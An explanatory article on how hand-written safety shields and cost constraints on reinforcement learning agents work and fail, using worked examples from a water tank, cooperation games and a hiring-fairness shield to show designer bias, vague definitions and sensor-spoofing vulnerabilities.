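# How hand-written safety constraints on learning agents fail: bias, vague definitions and new vulnerabilities

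## How a hand-written rule constrains a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Because the agent learns an action's consequences mainly by trying it, some trials will do harm, and in a chemical plant or on a road even one harmful trial may be unacceptable. Designers therefore often add a safety rule. They may forbid certain states, cap the damage an agent can accumulate, or attach a component that overrides dangerous actions. Such a rule is a hand-written constraint because a person decided its content, whereas other systems learn their constraints from data.

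### Agents, rewards and policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that has to learn to run a hot-water tank using as little energy as possible. Water flows in through a valve, and a heater keeps it warm. The energy this takes depends on how full the tank is, but the exact relationship isn't known in advance. The *state* is the current situation, here the water level and the valve setting. The *actions* are opening and closing the valve. The *reward* is a number the agent, here the controller, receives after each action, and it would be higher when the heater uses less energy. A *policy* gives the probability of the agent choosing each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward.

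The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the quantity to maximise as

R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π is the policy, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, E is the average over everything that chance might do, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

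Having several agents learn at once complicates this in two ways. First, the outcome of each time step depends on the *joint action*, the combination of everything the agents do in that step. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (four agents with four actions each have 256), and a joint action can be dangerous even when each individual action would be safe on its own, as when two robots step into the same empty square. Second, the problem each agent faces is *non-stationary*, meaning that the same action in the same state starts to have different results as the other agents learn and change their policies. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains that an agent which learns on its own in effect treats the others as part of its environment. Its estimate of an action's value therefore reflects how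 the others behaved when it gathered its data. That estimate can become outdated as they change their policies, and so can a safety rule based on their past behavior.

### A limit on expected cost

One common way to write a safety rule is to give the agent a second score. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a *cost function* c(s, a) assigns a number for harm to each state and action, separately from the reward, and the designer sets a limit d. The problem becomes:

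maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An agent can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. Subtracting the harm from the reward would not enforce these limits. If a collision carries a fixed penalty of 5, an agent that gains 6 by colliding will collide. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weighted sum requires someone to tune the weights and still does not guarantee that the agent respects any limit.

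Many algorithms do use a penalty internally, but they adjust it during training. They multiply the cost by a weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier from constrained optimisation, which they raise while C(π) is above d and lower when it is below. Because λ rises only in response to violations, the policy approaches the limit over many updates and may well break it in the meantime.

The limit also applies to an average. If each crash costs 1 and d is 0.1, then (ignoring discounting) a policy that crashes in one run out of ten obeys the rule. That is sometimes what the designer wants, but it is useless for a robot arm whose motors burn out the first time they exceed a certain torque. There, the designer needs a constraint that holds at every step. Amato distinguishes the two families on this point, because methods that bound expected cost leave individual violations possible, while shields act on each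 unsafe action before it happens.

### Computing a shield

A *shield* is a component that blocks unsafe actions, replaces them or makes them less likely. Its *safety specification* formally defines what counts as safe. In the classical version, which Alshiekh and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning, the designer writes the specification and a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm derives the shield from these.

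For the tank, the specification is a short formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always, next or eventually. The level must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The model includes only what is relevant to these requirements. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second. The model leaves out the heater and its energy use.

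The algorithm combines the two into a game with 602 states and two players. The environment picks any behaviour the model allows, and the system picks the valve action. Solving the game means finding every state from which the system can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in these states.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that nobody wrote by hand. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to six litres can flow in while none flows out, so from 94 litres the tank could reach 100. A rule that checked only the present level would have intervened too late to prevent this. The shield also interferes no more than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever it disables an action, some environment consistent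 with the model and the observations so far would have made that action dangerous.

Both results hold only if the real environment fits the model. In the game, the system wins whenever the environment departs from the model, because it only has to perform correctly in environments that fit. The shield is therefore not designed to handle departures such as a leaking valve that lets in 3 litres per second.

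### Blocking an action and replacing it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In the first case, it removes the unsafe actions and the agent chooses among the rest. In the second, the agent chooses freely, and the shield passes safe choices on to the environment and replaces unsafe ones with a different action.

Replacement works with nearly any agent, including one that has already finished training, while blocking needs a learning algorithm that can accept a changing list of permitted actions. But if the agent chooses to open the valve and the shield closes it instead, it is unclear which action should get the credit for what follows. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The learner can penalize the action it proposed, or it can give that action the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second option, an unsafe choice can become part of the best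 policy the agent finds, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Neither option guarantees a final policy free of unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Shields that deal in probabilities

Where chance plays a large part, a classical shield tends to forbid almost everything, since nearly every action carries a tiny risk of eventually leading to a safety violation. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) proposed a more tolerant test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. The test takes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after each action and compares it with the figure for the safest action available. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the tolerance. At δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, at 0.5 it blocks any action more than twice as risky as the safest one, and at 1 it permits only the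 safest.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses the same letter, δ, for an absolute ceiling, so the shield allows any action whose risk is at most δ. A higher δ makes this shield less strict. Anyone who copied a threshold from one paper into the other's software would get roughly the opposite of what they intended.

Such local tests do not cap the total risk. An agent that takes a fresh 1 per cent risk on each of a hundred steps ends in disaster about 63 per cent of the time, although each step looked acceptable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully fix this without some unnecessary interference. In the paper's counterexample, the agent has an equal chance of reaching either of two states. Each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the designer accepts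 a total risk of one half. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one state stays within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both exceeds the limit. The shield's decision depends only on the state that came up, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let through an unacceptable one.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop the threshold altogether. Their shield leaves every action on the menu unless it is certainly unsafe, and changes the odds. It multiplies the probability of each action under the agent's policy by the action's estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

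π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s)

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the shielded one, and the sum runs over all available actions b. Suppose an agent takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the chance of being safe is 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.45 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by 0.60 gives the new probabilities, 0.75 for the safer action and 0.25 for the other. The agent's overall chance of acting safely rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

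The riskier action still happens a quarter of the time. The formula also only compares actions with each other, so if both had a safety of 0.3, the shield would change nothing. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, as measured by the designer's own safety model. Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each of several agents a shield of this type in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and they state that the improvement holds in expectation and is not guaranteed at any single step. As usually written, the formula also covers only the next action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that a designer can extend it several steps ahead by adding future transitions to the rules, but that specifying them exactly may be cumbersome.

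The safety figures are calculated from both rules and sensor data. In a driving example by Yang and colleagues, a neural network uses data from a camera or another sensor to estimate a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead. A rule written by the designer sets the probability of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating therefore has a 0.72 probability of causing a crash, which gives it a safety of 0.28.

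### What the designer has to decide

Each of these constraints depends on several decisions that a person has to make. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires most of them as inputs. The table lists these decisions for the water tank and for one of their test worlds, a grid in which the agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava.

| Decision | Water tank | Slippery grid |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule can observe | Water level, valve setting | The agent's situation on the grid |
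| What counts as unsafe | Overflowing, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Ever entering the lava |
| Threshold | No violation at all | A risk of 0.01, or of 0.001 |
| Model of the environment | Inflow of 1–2 litres per second when open, outflow of 0–1 | A 0.1 chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilts |
| Fallback action | Some permitted action, fixed in advance | The least risky actions available |

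A small change in one entry can alter the agent's behaviour considerably. On the grid, the threshold determines how far the agent must keep from the lava, so choosing 0.001 instead of 0.01 changes its route. The definition of "unsafe" can also hide a time limit. One sample specification from Pranger and Könighofer counts only violations within the next fifteen steps, which excludes any that take longer to occur.

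The designer also writes the translation from the agent's raw observations to the simpler states of the model, and the shield cannot use any information that this translation discards.

The *fallback action* is what the system does when the rule forbids or interrupts the agent's own choice. It gets the least attention in the formal work. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any "arbitrary but fixed" safe action. Pranger and Könighofer leave it to the user and suggest doing nothing, braking, taking the least risky action, or taking the safe action that the agent itself rates highest. The choice hardly matters in the tank, but braking and doing nothing are very different actions for a car in traffic.

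### Why write rules at all

The main attraction of a shield is protection during training. A penalty in the reward teaches an agent to avoid harm only after it has caused some, whereas a shield works from the first step, when the policy is still close to random, regardless of how slowly the agent learns. On the slippery grid, Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents learned the task early and had few accidents.

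A hand-written rule also makes it unnecessary to analyse the neural network that makes the decisions. The safety guarantee rests on the specification and the model, which can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. In experiments by Jansen and colleagues with the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full models of the same systems. Shielded agents in these experiments also learned from far fewer episodes, so the rule did not reduce performance.

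People can also read hand-written rules. The tank's specification is four lines long. Pranger and Könighofer's software names the grid regions and movement limits in the models it generates, so that an engineer can check them against the real environment. Unlike a neural network, the tank's specification has a line that permits the level to fall below 10 litres, and an engineer who thinks it never should can find that line and change it.

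### Biases, vague definitions and vulnerabilities

A hand-written rule can be readable and still be the wrong rule. Chatterji and Acar list among the limitations of their own method that hand-designed constraints "may introduce biases, under-specified definitions, or system vulnerabilities" which research has yet to address fully. They did not test for these problems. Their experiments measure how well shields steer agents towards cooperation in games.

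All three dangers appear in the simple examples. *Designer bias* is a systematic tilt towards some outcomes, agents or groups that comes from the designer's choices in writing the rule. In the worked example, 0.3 might be the estimated chance of avoiding a collision, or the designer might have chosen it simply because they preferred a different action. The formula gives 0.75 and 0.25 either way. Chatterji and Acar define safety broadly enough to cover both cases, since their specifications may describe a social norm or a preferred outcome of a game, with no harm involved.

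An *under-specified definition* leaves relevant situations undecided or can be satisfied equally well by clearly different behaviours. For example, a controller that keeps the tank at 5 litres meets its specification as fully as one that keeps it at 90, even though 5 litres is too little for a bath.

A rule that acts on observations creates new vulnerabilities because an adversary can falsify those observations. This adds to the system's *attack surface*, the points at which an outsider can influence it. For example, someone who makes the tank's sensor read 50 litres when the true level is 98 can get the shield to approve opening the valve. The tank may overflow within three seconds, even though the specification, the model and the threshold are all exactly as the designer intended.

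## Shields that steer agents towards cooperation in games

Chatterji and Acar count compliance with any specification as safety, so they can use shields to promote cooperation as well as to prevent harm. They put shields on agents in small games where self-interested learners tend to do badly, and measure how the agents' behaviour and rewards change.

The shields are short programs in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The simplest, for a game with two actions called Stag and Hare, has four lines. Two take the agent's current probabilities of choosing each action from its policy. The third makes the next state unsafe if the agent plays Hare, and the fourth makes it safe otherwise. Longer programs add "sensors", inputs that describe the situation, such as whether a partner is close by. The shield then uses the formula from Yang and colleagues to shift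 the agent's probabilities towards the actions the program rates as safer.

Nothing in those four lines concerns harm. Swapping the two action names would give an equally valid shield that marks hunting a stag as unsafe. Chatterji and Acar mention that a designer could build shields for uncooperative behaviour in much the same way.

### Two equilibria in Stag-Hunt

Stag-Hunt is a standard model of trust in game theory. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, to hunt a stag, which takes two people to catch, or a hare, which takes one. In Chatterji and Acar's version, an agent earns 5 per round if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. Their other figures imply that an agent hunting the stag alone loses 1, while its partner earns 3 from the hare.

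If both agents hunt the stag, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. The same is true if both hunt hares. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent randomly plays Stag 60 per cent of the time and earns an average of 2.6 per round.

Agents without a shield settled on Hare and earned about 2 per round, probably because Hare earns more early in training. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, and against a random partner Stag earns 2 on average while Hare earns 2.5. As each agent shifts towards Hare, Stag becomes an even worse choice for its partner.

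Agents with a shield against Hare earned exactly 5 in every run because the shield left them only one action. Chatterji and Acar prove that such a shield exists for any game. The experiment confirms that the software works and that the imposed outcome is better for both agents, but the agents had nothing to learn.

The shield for the mixed equilibrium compares an agent's last 50 actions with the 60/40 target and rates each action as less safe the further its frequency is from the target. Agents with this shield earned about 2.6 per round and played Stag 58 per cent of the time.

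As printed, however, that seven-line program could not have steered the agents. With only two actions, an agent that plays Stag 20 percentage points too often must play Hare 20 points too rarely. Both differences are 0.2, so both actions get a safety score of 0.8, and equal scores leave the policy unchanged. Since the agents did end up close to the target, the code that produced these results probably differs from the published program, perhaps by penalising only the overplayed action.

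### Cooperation that is not an equilibrium

In the Centipede game, two agents take turns choosing to continue or stop while a shared pot grows. An agent that stops takes half the pot plus 1 and leaves its partner half the pot minus 1. If neither stops, they split a much larger pot equally. The standard analysis works backwards from the last turn. The last agent to move does better by stopping, so its partner does better by stopping one turn earlier, and so on, until the first agent stops on the first turn.

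Chatterji and Acar's shield classifies stopping the game as unsafe. Shielded agents played all 50 steps from the start of training and earned 100.5 in every run. Unshielded agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, averaged about 42. Their results differed hugely between runs, as some pairs learned to cooperate and most of the others quit early.

The shield fixes a problem with exploration here. When both agents choose at random, they both continue only 25 per cent of the time, so they reach the sixth stage in about one game in a thousand and seldom learn how much reward a long game gives.

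The public goods game adds uncertainty. Each of two agents has 2 coins per round and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor f and divides it equally, so each contributed coin returns f/2 to the agent that gave it. Contributing benefits the pair when f is above 1, but it benefits the contributor only when f is above 2. The factor varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, and the agents know its value before they choose.

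Unshielded agents responded to each round's factor, keeping their coins when it was below 1 and contributing when it was above 2. Chatterji and Acar wanted agents to follow the factor's long-run average instead. Their shield keeps a running estimate of this average and favours contributing if the estimate is at least 1 and keeping the coins if it is lower. The shield intervenes more weakly the further a round's factor is from the average. At a distance of one standard deviation, the disfavoured action has only about a 0.32 chance of counting as unsafe.

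Shielded agents generally earned at least as much as unshielded ones and cooperated more consistently. When the factor averaged 0.5, they learned to keep their coins, but they earned slightly less because they also kept them in the occasional round with a high factor.

Chatterji and Acar describe this shield as directing agents to the game's expected Nash equilibrium. That is accurate when the mean is below 1 or above 2, but not in between. At 1.5, each contributed coin returns only 0.75 to its owner, so keeping the coins pays better whatever the partner does. The only equilibrium is for both agents to keep their coins, but the shield favours contributing them. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge in the appendix that agents will "err on the side of a cooperative strategy" in this range. Setting the threshold at 1 instead of 2 was a value judgement, which the word "equilibrium" obscures. The choice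 is attractive because, at a mean of 1.5, two contributors each end up with 3 coins instead of 2.

The distinction also affects whether the designer can later remove the shield. Once both agents in Stag-Hunt hunt the stag, neither has a reason to stop, so the designer might be able to remove it. In Centipede, or in the public goods game at 1.5, an agent that lost its shield could earn more by defecting, so the shield would have to stay.

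### Two shields with almost the same safety score

The grid version of Stag-Hunt gives agents much more opportunity to learn. Two agents move around a 5-by-5 board with one stag and two plants. An agent that steps onto a plant earns 2 points. If both agents step onto the stag's square together, each earns 10, but an agent that does so alone loses 2. Harvested plants and attacked stags reappear elsewhere, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

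Chatterji and Acar wrote two shields for this game. The strong shield requires an agent to approach a distant stag, wait beside it until the partner arrives, and attack once both agents are beside it. Any other action is unsafe. The weak shield requires only the joint attack, and an additional line makes every action safe while the stag is not next to the agent.

| Average per episode | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
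|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught, as reported | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Plants harvested | 18.74 | 18.73 | 11.33 |
| Reward in training | 13.71 | 68.48 | 386.86 |
| Safety by the shield's own rule | none reported | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The figures of 12.8 and 77.3 for joint hunts seem to count each hunt twice, once for each agent, because the rewards add up only that way. The actual numbers would then be about 6.4 and 38.7. Either way, agents with the strong shield caught six times as many stags as those with the weak one and earned more than five times as much, even though the two safety scores are almost identical.

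The scores of 0.96 and 0.95 are so close because each measures compliance with a different rule. Each score is the probability that an agent's policy satisfies its own shield, averaged over the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* says the probability of safety in this kind of shield is "according to the encoded specification". An agent with the weak shield gets a perfect score at every step it spends away from the stag, whatever it does there, whereas an agent with the strong shield has to approach, wait and attack to keep its score high. The scores therefore don't show which pair of agents behaved more safely.

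Hunting alone is the only thing this game penalizes, and neither score measures it. The weak shield has no rule for an agent that stands beside the stag without its partner, so attacking then counts as perfectly safe, even though it leads to a penalty. Agents with the weak shield received more than twice as many of these penalties as unshielded agents, yet still scored 0.96.

The strong shield requires an agent to wait for its partner, but agents using it still received twice as many penalties as unshielded ones. The definition of "beside" may be one cause. If it includes diagonal squares, an agent on a diagonal needs two moves to reach the stag, while its partner may need only one. Both would follow the rule by moving towards the stag, but the partner would arrive alone.

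Whether this makes the strong shield dangerous depends on what a failed hunt represents. By the corrected counts, about 69 per cent of hunts failed under the weak shield and about 22 per cent under the strong one. Unshielded agents almost never succeeded, but they also hunted much less. If a failed hunt is a small business loss, the strong shield is the best of the three options, since its agents earn far more even after the penalties. If it is an injury, twice as many injuries is a serious objection. The safety score leaves out the penalties, so it cannot be used to decide whether the strong shield is dangerous.

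Chatterji and Acar recognise that reward and safety alone do not fully capture cooperation in this game, so they also report hunts and penalties. They trained each set-up from five random starting points, although some charts for the grid list only three. These runs are enough to establish the very large difference in stags caught, but not to show that the strong shield causes fewer penalties than the weak one, because the results for the two overlap considerably.

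In a test with more agents, unshielded agents that shared all their networks mostly gathered plants, the low-risk choice. They scored close to zero on safety because ignoring the stag violated the strong shield's rule. Someone who saw only that score might assume these agents were reckless.

Even an experiment with an ordinary hazard has this weakness. In a balancing task, a cart has to keep a pole upright while staying out of the leftmost and rightmost quarters of the screen. The shield counts a move as unsafe only if the cart is already in a forbidden quarter and moves further towards that side, so the move that takes the cart across the boundary counts as safe. Chatterji and Acar point this out and suggest checking the next position instead, though they expect little difference. Shielded PPO agents reached an almost perfect safety score within ten training episodes, compared with about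 0.88 for an unshielded agent. Since the score leaves out these crossings, a count of how often each cart entered the forbidden zones would have been more informative.

The mathematical guarantee is circular in the same way. Chatterji and Acar prove that a group of shielded agents is at least as safe as the same group without shields, as measured by each agent's own shield. The proof would also hold for a shield that forbids hunting stags. Agents with that shield would earn 2 per round in the simple game and score a perfect 1.00.

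### How a norm reaches agents that have no shield

A shield can also affect agents that don't have one. PPO trains two neural networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. Designers often let agents share networks (parameter sharing) so that the agents learn from each other's experience. Chatterji and Acar compared agents that shared neither network, only the critic, or both.

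A shielded agent is trained with a penalty that is zero when its policy fully complies with the shield and grows as compliance falls. This penalty changes the actor's weights, so if unshielded agents choose their actions with the same actor, their behaviour changes too, even though no shield adjusts their action probabilities.

To test this, Chatterji and Acar had five agents play the public goods game and gave anywhere from zero to five of them a shield that always makes them contribute. Overall cooperation rose with the number of shields, but shielded agents contribute regardless of what the others do, so the rise alone does not show that cooperation spread. Better evidence is that, with the same number of shields, cooperation was at least as high when agents shared both networks as when they shared less. The effect was stronger in the grid game, where two shields among five agents were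 enough to produce much more cooperation with both networks shared than without.

This helps when the norm is a good one. With a mean factor between 1 and 5, more shields meant more cooperation and higher rewards. With a mean of 0.5, cooperation still rose with more shields, but rewards fell. Each contributed coin then becomes half a coin on average, which the five agents split, so the contributor gets back a tenth of a coin and the group loses half a coin.

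Agents that shared both networks cooperated the most in this setting too. An unshielded agent could have kept its coins and still collected its share of the pool, but it learned through the shared network to contribute at its own expense. Chatterji and Acar describe the result as lower reward "with the benefit of the agents instead cooperating", but it is hard to see the benefit when cooperation makes the whole group poorer. The simpler shield favors cooperation whether or not it helps the group. Their shield for two agents avoids this mistake by estimating the mean factor to distinguish contribution from waste.

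Sharing networks does not reliably favour cooperation. In Chatterji and Acar's grid game, agents that shared both networks without any shield did worst of all. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied 900 unshielded agents that all used one network and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. In this game, each player does better by defecting, though both would gain from cooperation. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more, most severely where the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Dividing the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently reduced the problem. The agents used a different learning algorithm from PPO, so the result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that a shared network can spread defection as well as cooperative norms.

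Sharing a network can also cause problems when agents need to behave differently. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, note that agents which share a whole network often end up behaving alike, and *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that too much sharing may suppress differences between their policies. The agents in Chatterji and Acar's games all have the same actions and payoffs, so a norm that suits one of them suits the rest. But in a warehouse where one robot carries glass, a shield that keeps it slow would not suit the others. If the robots share an actor that cannot tell them apart, the others may become slow as well.

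Such a side effect would be hard to trace, because an agent that learned the norm through a shared network has no shield for an engineer to inspect. Removing the original shield would not immediately remove the behaviour, because training has already stored it in the weights.

### When choosing an equilibrium means taking sides

Chatterji and Acar present this steering, or equilibrium selection, as one purpose of a shield rather than an unfortunate side effect. When a game has several equilibria, agents that each pursue their own reward can settle on one that is worse for all of them, and no agent can escape it by changing its behaviour alone. A designer who knows the better outcome can write it into the shield.

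Agents built on large language models, like simpler learners, can settle on the worse equilibrium. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of these agents settled on Hare in 90 per cent of runs of a repeated Stag-Hunt, earning 1.30 on average. When one agent learned to influence how its partner learned, the pairs consistently settled on Stag and both agents earned about 3.96. A designer can therefore get agents to the better equilibrium without forbidding anything, although someone must still decide that one agent should influence the other.

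In Stag-Hunt that decision is easy, because both agents prefer the same equilibrium. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such games with *bargaining problems*, which have several good equilibria that favour different players. Its example is an uneven version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

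A shield that forbids Stravinsky produces a larger total payoff, 5 instead of 4, while one that forbids Bach gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. A designer could also have both agents follow the same coin toss, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and maximises the product of these averages. Each option follows a defensible principle, and the agents would coordinate perfectly under all three. Both shields that forbid an action would score 1.00 on safety, so nobody could tell from the score which player the designer had favoured.

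The problem gets worse if the agents come from different designers. If one designer forbade Bach and the other forbade Stravinsky, both agents would comply perfectly with their own shields and earn nothing in every round. The proof that shields make a group at least as safe as it would be without them would still apply.

Stastny and colleagues distinguish the easy cases from the difficult ones. They consider different measures of welfare, such as the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player. Each measure must be impartial, so that swapping the players' positions makes no difference. The outcome it ranks highest must also be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. If all such measures favour the same equilibrium, the designer can select it without taking sides, even if one player would prefer another outcome. For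 example, payoffs of 15 and 10 are better than 1 and 11 by any such measure, although the second player loses 1. When the measures disagree, as they do in the uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, choosing an equilibrium means choosing whose interests count for more. A shield then has a designer bias whichever equilibrium it enforces. The designer may have good reasons for this bias, but should state them.

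A rule that no agent could reasonably object to in one game can become objectionable after a small change. In Chatterji and Acar's two-player public goods game, both agents start each round with 2 coins, and contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If both contribute everything, each ends with 3 coins. If one agent instead starts with 2 coins and the other with 10, the pool grows from 12 to 18 and each gets 9, so the poorer agent gains 7 and the richer one loses 1. The same shield, which always favours contribution, would then redistribute wealth from the richer agent to the poorer one.

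Chatterji and Acar's experiments cannot show how common such biases are. Their games involve at most five agents, all with the same payoffs. They also wrote every shield themselves, so it is unknown how much the results depend on the designer.

Research on *social laws* offers a method for making that comparison. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in the 1990s. Social laws are restrictions that keep agents from getting in each other's way, much like traffic rules. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) judge a law by how much each agent can still achieve under it. They calculate the reward an agent would get if the others did nothing, then the fraction it would keep in the worst case if every agent obeyed the law and followed a plan that would be optimal if it were acting alone. Multiplying the two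 gives the agent's guaranteed reward under that law.

In one test, agents cross a grid and can move fast or slowly. A fast step carries a smaller penalty but may end in the wrong square, while a slow one always works. A law banning fast steps helped agents travelling in opposite lanes when those steps were unreliable, but only added to their penalties when the steps always worked. For agents swapping corners under a rule to move clockwise, the ban helped on small grids and hurt on large ones. A compliance score would not have shown whether the law helped, because agents can fully obey a law that has no benefit.

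Fernandez and colleagues point out that each agent would prefer the law that gives it the highest guaranteed earnings, and that the designer must weigh these preferences against each other. They leave how to do so for future work. The agents in their speed-limit test had symmetrical tasks, so a law that helped one helped the other equally.

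## Shields that enforce fairness between groups

Designers of automated hiring and lending systems also have to weigh one group's losses against another's, and one kind of shield requires them to put numbers on that tradeoff. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a component that monitors a trained classifier as it accepts or rejects people one at a time. The component overrides some decisions to keep a chosen measure of fairness between two groups within a limit.

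This case concerns a single decision-maker rather than a team of learning agents. The designer bias here is an unequal burden on groups, rather than a preference for one equilibrium in a game. For example, the rule may cause qualified members of one group to lose more jobs than those of another.

### What the designer supplies

In the paper's running example, a company in a country with two official languages uses a machine-learning model to screen applicants for a customer service team. The designer names the groups, here the speakers of each language, then chooses a fairness measure. *Demographic parity* compares the share of applicants accepted from each group. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison but counts only qualified applicants. The designer also sets the largest gap allowed, the number of applicants after which the shield must meet that limit (the time horizon), and the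 penalty for changing a decision.

The shield sees only an applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing it. It has no access to experience or education.

Even in this simple example, fairness can be measured in conflicting ways. Cano and colleagues first compare the two languages' shares of the finished team, then suggest comparing the acceptance rates of each language's applicants. Suppose 80 applicants speak language A, 20 speak language B, and there are 20 jobs. To split the team evenly, the company would have to accept half of the B speakers but only an eighth of the A speakers. Equal acceptance rates would give a team of 16 A speakers and 4 B speakers.

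### How the shield finds the cheapest changes

An algorithm prepares the shield in advance by working backwards from the last applicant. A final tally costs nothing if its gap is within the limit. Otherwise its cost is infinite, so the shield never allows it. For each earlier tally, the algorithm calculates the lowest expected cost v of the decisions still to come:

v = Σ θ(x) · min( v_follow, c + v_change )

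Here x is a possible next applicant paired with the classifier's recommendation, θ(x) is the probability of that pair, and c is the cost of changing the recommendation. v_follow and v_change are the expected later costs if the shield follows or changes the recommendation. At runtime, the shield chooses the option with the lower expected cost.

Suppose the two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.1. The company has accepted 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 48 from group B, with two B applicants to come, so it must accept at least one of them. The classifier rejects 60 per cent of B applicants, and each decision the shield changes carries a penalty of 1. If the classifier rejects the next applicant, the shield can overturn that decision for a penalty of 1, or let it stand and make sure the last applicant is accepted. The second option has an average penalty of only 0.6,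 because the classifier may accept the last applicant anyway, so the shield lets the rejection stand. Two equally good applicants can therefore get different decisions because one of them came last.

For demographic parity, the algorithm tracks only four counts, the applicants and acceptances in each group, so the calculation takes about one second for 100 applicants. If its probabilities are wrong, the shield may change more decisions than necessary, but the gap in acceptance rates still ends up within the limit because the shield counts actual decisions. The water-tank shield, by contrast, loses its safety guarantee when its model is wrong.

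Enforcing equal opportunity also requires finding out after each decision whether the applicant was qualified, but a bank may never learn whether a person it turned down would have repaid the loan.

### Five changes or none

Suppose 50 people from each group apply. The classifier accepts 30 from group A and 20 from group B, and these are exactly the qualified applicants. The acceptance rates are therefore 0.6 and 0.4. Under demographic parity with an allowed gap of 0.1, the shield has to reduce the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. Each changed decision moves one group's rate by 0.02, so at least five decisions must change. Under equal opportunity, the shield changes no decisions, because both groups have an acceptance rate of 1 among the qualified.

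| Changes | Acceptance rates, A and B | Rates among the qualified, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Reject five qualified people from A | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.83 and 1.00 |
| Accept five unqualified people from B | 0.60 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Reject three from A, accept two from B | 0.54 and 0.44 | 0.90 and 1.00 |

If every change carries the same penalty, the shield could make any of the three repairs, but their effects on people differ greatly. In the first, five qualified applicants lose a job because of their group, and the gap in equal opportunity rises to 0.17. In the second, no applicant loses anything, but the employer has to hire five people who cannot do the work. The designer therefore decides who bears the burden when setting the penalties. Setting a higher penalty for overturning an acceptance than a rejection, for example, would lead to the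 second repair.

The example assumes that the classifier is right about who is qualified, so it doesn't show that equal opportunity is the better measure. If the company tested everyone in language A, it may have marked capable B speakers as unqualified. Equal opportunity would then show no gap, while demographic parity would at least show the difference in acceptance rates. The shield cannot detect whether the classifier is right, so the designer has to judge how likely that is.

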